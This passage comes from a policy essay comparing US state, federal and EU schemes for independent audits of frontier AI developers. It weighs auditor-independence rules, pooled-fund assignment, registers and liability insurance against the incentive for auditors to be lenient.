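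Some AI accidents may also be crimes or involve national secrets. Under American law, the FBI takes priority if the attorney general concludes that someone may have caused a transport accident deliberately, but the NTSB can continue its own investigation. National secrets are harder to handle because the government might have a better reason than the developer to keep the findings private.

The closest American precedent in computing was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up inside the Department of Homeland Security in 2022. The board had no subpoena power and included people from the technology industry, but in 2024 it reported that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. The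 administration didn't need Congress's permission because no statute had established the board.

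## Who would choose and pay the auditor under new AI laws and proposals?

Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028, but each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. California and Connecticut have passed laws under which the state approves private assessors, but the laws don't require any company to hire one, and companies that do will still pay the assessor themselves. Several proposals would take the choice of auditor away from developers, but no legislature seems to have adopted one.

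Many of these laws and bills use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers.

| | Status | Who picks the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with compulsory audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | The law names nobody |
| California SB 813 | Law, voluntary for companies | Company | Company, at market rates | State agency, which can end an IVO's designation |
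| Connecticut pilot | Law, voluntary for companies | Company, from up to five approved IVOs | Usually the company | State consumer protection department |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Developer | Developer at least gives free access | European Commission can run its own evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Usually the developer, from licensed IVOs | Usually the developer | Commerce Department |

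### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Its audit rule covers developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

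The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the audit's results. The auditor may still have a financial reason to please the developer if it hopes to be hired again the next year.

The law doesn't define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a large consulting contract or free computing credits may not. The ban also seems to apply to the auditing firm rather than its staff. If a member of the audit team owned $50,000 of the developer's shares, the firm would have to disclose this in its report, but the law doesn't expressly require the firm to take that person off the audit.

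The EU's Digital Services Act already sets stricter rules for a similar kind of audit, which very large online platforms must undergo. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares that audit with the Illinois one. The platforms also choose and pay their auditors, but an auditor can't have sold them related services in the year before the audit and must promise not to do so in the year after. A platform must also change auditors after ten years. The Illinois audit rules contain no such limits, and they don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor that has just criticised it.

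The audit is also fairly narrow. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which mainly requires developers to write and follow a safety framework and publish certain information. A developer that set lenient safety thresholds could therefore pass an honest audit. The advantage of this narrow scope is that other people can check the auditor's findings. Whether a developer reviewed its safeguards before releasing a model is a matter of fact, so an auditor who got it wrong would have trouble defending the error as a difference of opinion.

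However, outsiders may see too little to check the auditor's work. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but it can first remove trade secrets and information that might endanger security if it describes what it removed and why. Even the state's attorney general receives the redacted copy. The developer can also make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. These precautions may protect secrets, but they leave an auditor with few records to show anyone who later questions its work.

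Illinois doesn't license the auditors or name a body to review them. The law's penalties apply to developers and are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even $3 million is 0.6 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest developer the audit rule covers.

Illinois will also charge large developers a compulsory fee, divided among them, to cover the cost of administering the law. The state could pay auditors the same way, but the fee does not currently cover them.

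### Did California's SB 813 pass?

California's senate accepted the final amendments to SB 813 by 37 votes to none on 30 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill into law on 9 September, according to the official record reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, wrongly said in an essay that the bill had failed.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes an early version of SB 813 that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. That version would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The final law dropped that protection. Under it, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

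Dropping the presumption gave developers less to gain from choosing a lenient assessor, whose certificate could otherwise have defeated a billion-dollar claim. But it also gave them less reason to hire an IVO at all, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms that the scheme is voluntary. Connecticut's pilot faces the same trade-off. Kalkar and colleagues write that companies verified there can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which LawAI describes as help in court short of a complete shield.

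California's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to set the requirements for becoming an independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO may accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not a fee that depends on the result. Each year, it must report any funding change that affects its independence. The agency's procedures for suspending or removing an IVO must cover conflicts of interest, misleading statements and lapses in cybersecurity.

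The agency must also consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. This could be the strictest condition in any of these laws. If the agency reads the phrase broadly, some evaluators that now use developers' offices and equipment might not qualify, even if a charity pays all their salaries. A narrower reading would cover only control over the IVO's staff and conclusions.

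The developers will have some influence over who chooses and pays the auditor, because the law requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know how the systems work, and each has a reason to point out a rule that favours a rival, but they may all prefer an assessor who asks less of their companies.

### A register of AI auditors

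Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, anyone who sells audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with California law must register with a state agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public will be able to report auditor misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

A registered auditor can't take on an audit if a relationship with the client would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would have extended this ban to 12 months after the audit, and would have barred auditors from judging a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final wording, an auditor could ask the client for a job within days of signing a favourable report. The longer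 ban would have made it harder to recruit auditors, which may be why legislators softened it.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that running the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the scheme. If 50 registered auditors had to split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small nonprofit.

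The register should expose auditors who lie about their qualifications or hide a conflict of interest. It is less likely to catch auditors who are slightly too lenient, because their clients have no reason to complain and other people will rarely know enough to.

### Europe's second look

The EU's AI Act doesn't explicitly require audits of how developers test their most capable models. But under its code of practice, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" give outside evaluators free access to test them, Fortune (2026) reported. The developer appoints the evaluators, but doesn't need them if the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and publicly but found no one qualified. The field is small, so the second exception may sometimes genuinely apply.

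The Act itself lets the European Commission check the results by evaluating a model or appointing independent experts to do so, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. It also selects a scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers and can alert it to dangerous models. Developers do not choose or pay these experts.

This power is the closest any of the laws comes to a back-check, but the Commission can use it only when a developer's own information is inadequate or when it wants to investigate a serious risk. Random checks of ordinary evaluations would do more to deter leniency, because an evaluator could then face a second look even when nobody suspected a problem. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026, so it's too early to judge how well they work.

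### The federal bill and the voluntary accord

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and Kalkar and colleagues report that they would assess the largest developers every six months. Trahan's summary (2026) says developers that broke the bill's transparency and reporting rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

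IVOs would have a harder job under this bill than auditors will have in Illinois. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, an IVO would judge whether a developer's framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. A developer therefore couldn't pass just by following a weak framework. But adequacy is more a matter of judgement than compliance is, so an assessor could more easily be lenient without anyone being able to prove it.

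An unfavorable report could also have much greater consequences. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could then act on an alarming report, but developers would also have more reason to prefer an IVO unlikely to write one.

An earlier draft, published in June, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, an IVO might refuse to assess a technology that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But the protection would also lower *C*, the cost to an assessor of being caught, because careless leniency is not usually wilful misconduct.

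The FRONTIER Act would also override new state requirements on AI auditing, BillTrack50 reports. If it passed in this form, developers might never have to undergo the Illinois audit. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte, Rep. Scott Peters, who supports the bill, welcomed uniform standards in place of separate state rules. A single federal system would spare developers repeated, similar audits, but a weakness in it would affect the whole country.

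The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary measures. Latham & Watkins note that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 creating a voluntary government review of new models. Kalkar and colleagues say that leading developers and the administration have endorsed a "voluntary accord", under which developers would keep choosing and paying for their own evaluations. They worry that this will weaken independent verification. An accord may lead to more evaluations, but an evaluator that upset a developer would have little legal protection if the developer then chose someone else.

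### Licensed verifiers that compete for clients

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned his version into model legislation.

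Supporters of private verification argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that rules written today will soon be out of date. A private verifier could win clients with a faster or more reliable test without waiting for a legislature to approve it.

An auditor could win clients by being easy to please. LawAI makes this objection, and evidence from vehicle testing suggests the danger is real. Kalkar and colleagues add that credit rating agencies had government approval before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get the top rating from one agency could still go to another.

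Fathom replies that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". In the renewal model, this threat increases what a verifier would lose if caught. Suppose that hiding a flaw would bring a verifier $0.6 million in expected future business, as in the earlier example, and that losing its licence would cost it $20 million. Hiding the flaw would then lose the verifier money on average if the chance of discovery were above 3 per cent.

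But a verifier's poor work may come to light only after a disaster. If the hidden flaw has a 1 per cent chance of causing one, and nobody would otherwise discover the verifier's leniency, the expected penalty is only $0.2 million. If the government reran enough tests to have a 10 per cent chance of finding the omission, the expected penalty would rise to $2 million. Fathom's reply is therefore convincing only if the government checks verifiers' work before an accident happens.

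Checking a verifier's work would require some of the expertise that the government was hoping to buy from the private sector. It's also hard to tell a bad evaluation from a good one, so a verifier accused of leniency could often sincerely reply that experts disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

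Revoking a licence would also be awkward if there were only a few verifiers, since if one of two lost its licence, the other would have a monopoly. Like other penalties, the threat of revocation does not address the selection effect. A company could still pick the most lenient of the approved verifiers, of which Connecticut's pilot allows up to five.

### A fund that assigns the assessor

Kalkar and colleagues would still license independent verification organisations (IVOs), but developers would no longer choose which one assesses them. They propose a pooled fund, run by an administrator that neither developers nor IVOs help to govern. A separate body would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs.

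1. The law requires each company to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on how much work its systems are likely to need.
2. Qualified IVOs submit plans saying what they would test, what evidence they need and what it would cost.
3. A committee rejects plans that are technically inadequate or insecure, and compares the prices of the rest. It shares out the work by rotation or competition under published rules.
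4. The company can object to the chosen IVO only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.
5. The administrator pays the IVO in stages, for example when it finishes collecting data and when it delivers the final report.

The administrator would not see the findings, so it could hardly reward a good report or punish a bad one. IVOs would earn nothing extra for finding more failures, which should reassure developers. They also couldn't sell advice to the companies they assess, because an IVO could then add to its fixed fee by charging a developer for help with the faults it had just found.

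Under the proposal, the body that designates IVOs would also review some of their assessments, including randomly chosen ones, especially important ones, and ones that had attracted credible complaints. If an IVO's conclusions lacked support, it would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense. The fund would keep a reserve to pay for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original IVO could veto.

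An IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If it could only pass or fail developers, a developer might gain by withholding records, because an IVO with half the documents and no proof of danger might feel obliged to pass it.

One worry is that a few rich companies would supply most of the money. If one developer paid 40 per cent of a voluntary fund, it could get its way by hinting that it might withdraw. Kalkar and colleagues answer that payment would be compulsory, a publicly accountable body would approve the budget and developers would have no vote on assignments. This deals well with the threat of withdrawal, but as the American audit regulator found, a compulsory fee doesn't protect the budget from politicians.

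The proposal also lets developers give technical advice on what the administrator asks bidders to do, which could influence both the work and who is eligible for it. Suppose a developer argued, perhaps correctly, that only firms with a certain kind of secure facility should handle its models. That requirement might exclude every small evaluator and leave the administrator to choose between two large consulting firms that also hope to sell software built on those models.

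The fund would also create a new dependence. An IVO would no longer need to please developers, but it would need work from the administrator, which might be its only large customer. If the committee thought some risks were exaggerated, an evaluator known for studying them might struggle to win assignments. Kalkar and colleagues recognise the danger of political or ideological bias and say it needs more research. Choosing at random among the qualified bidders would reduce that danger but would sometimes pass over the best plan.

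Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that several necessary bodies don't exist yet. A legislature would have to create the administrator and give someone authority over it, and the rules for certifying evaluators haven't been written. A simpler first step would be to have developers keep paying the auditor but let an existing agency choose it. The Italian reform suggests this could help, since towns there kept paying their auditors after losing the power to choose them.

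### A clearinghouse and political pressure

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and support new auditing firms. The industry would pay, as in the pooled fund, but only companies that opted in would contribute.

An opt-in fee would be easier to introduce than a compulsory one, because developers would have less reason to fight it. But a developer that expected an embarrassing audit could stay out. To attract members, the clearinghouse would need to offer something valuable, such as audits that the government requires of companies selling it AI. Even then, a member could threaten to leave after a harsh report, which it could not do if the fee were compulsory.

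Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, also worry about politicians. They think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. In *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect neutral technical oversight by such agencies to erode as a result.

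They would therefore leave the technical work to private auditors and have the government oversee them. This would provide some protection, because a president who replaced the head of the clearinghouse would not also replace the auditors. But the new head could lower the standards for accreditation, or assign a favoured company's audit to a friendly auditor.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body approving IVOs could sit outside government, like ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees. It could also pay its staff more than government salary limits allow. But if it relied on a compulsory fee, it would still be subject to some political influence.

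Clear rules for assigning auditors may protect them better than the legal form of the body that assigns them. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether political pressure affected the choice if an official picks an auditor after weighing ten considerations. When a computer draws the name from a public list, as in Gujarat, anyone who wants a different result has to change the list or break the rule, which other people are more likely to notice.

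### Where would the auditors come from?

All these schemes need qualified people, who are scarce. Latham & Watkins expect the Illinois rules to limit the supply of auditors significantly in the short term. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits or may lack the independence the law requires.

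Illinois offers one way around this, because an auditor can qualify through experience of "employing or contracting with" people who have the technical knowledge. A large accounting firm could therefore supply the procedures and insurance, and hire AI specialists who know what to look for in a particular audit. The arrangement could fail if the specialists raised a concern and the accountants, who managed the client relationship, decided how to word it.

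California's register may also favour accountants. It exempts state-licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some reporting and independence rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This spares them from following two similar sets of rules, but it doesn't ensure that they know about AI.

Kalkar and colleagues propose using the pooled fund to pay for training and support new entrants. Evaluators would take competence tests, some of them hidden among their ordinary work. An IVO would get approval only for particular kinds of work, so a small group could qualify to test models for biological risks without understanding a developer's accounts or office security. If no single organisation had all the skills for an assessment, several could do it together, with one responsible for the result.

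These measures would take years, but the Illinois audits start in 2028. A state that insisted on strict independence from the start might find no auditors. If it relaxed the rules to get started, the first auditors could become established under weaker rules than anyone would otherwise have chosen.

The shortage might make auditors bolder, however. If six developers each needed an audit every year and only three firms could do them, an auditor that lost one client could quickly find another. The value of any one developer's future business, *V*, would be lower, and the developer would have fewer auditors to choose from. This advantage would disappear if developers could delay their audits or skip them because no suitable auditor was available, as the European code seems to allow.

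### Insurers with their own money at stake

LawAI would replace developer-paid IVOs with compulsory liability insurance for harm a developer's models might cause. The insurer would need to estimate the risk before setting a price, so it would have a reason to inspect the developer or hire evaluators to do so. A developer with weak safeguards would pay more or fail to get cover.

The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, and would look for a low price. Unlike an auditor, an insurer that underestimates the danger may have to pay for the damage. In the renewal model, leniency would then cost the insurer money whenever an accident led to a valid claim, even if nobody discovered a dishonest report.

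This works well for common accidents. An insurer that charges reckless drivers too little soon loses money, and either raises its prices or goes out of business. But nobody has a long enough record of AI catastrophes to estimate how often they happen. Suppose the true chance of one is 1 in 1,000 each year. An insurer that believed it was half that would have about a 95 per cent chance of going 50 years without a claim. It could undercut its more careful rivals for all that time, and might put them out of business.

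The losses could also be too large for any insurer to cover, which would weaken insurers' incentive to pay for inspections. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's share is only $1 million. An inspection that cost $5 million and halved the risk would save society $50 million a year on average. It would save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not pay for it. If the policy's limit were $20 billion, the inspection would save the insurer $10 million and be worth its cost.

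Nuclear insurance in the United States suggests a partial answer. Operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, and the law limits their liability beyond that. A similar scheme for AI could cover much larger losses than one insurer would accept. It would also give every developer a financial reason to want its rivals inspected properly, which developers lack when each hires its own auditor.

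But there are only a few leading AI developers to share the cost, compared with dozens of nuclear reactors. The same discovery or design fault might affect several developers at once, and a developer could go bankrupt before it had to pay. Some harms would also be hard to claim for. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, a court might not hold the developer liable, and its insurer would then lose nothing. The government would probably have to cover the largest losses, and an insurer that expected this would have less reason to be careful.

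Insurers' inspections would also normally be private. The public might learn that a developer was insured, but not what the insurer found or what the policy excluded.

Insurance could work alongside an assigned assessor. Kalkar and colleagues list insurers among those who would use IVOs' findings. An insurer with several billion dollars at risk would read an IVO's report more sceptically than most officials have time to, and could charge a higher premium if the report was vague about something important.
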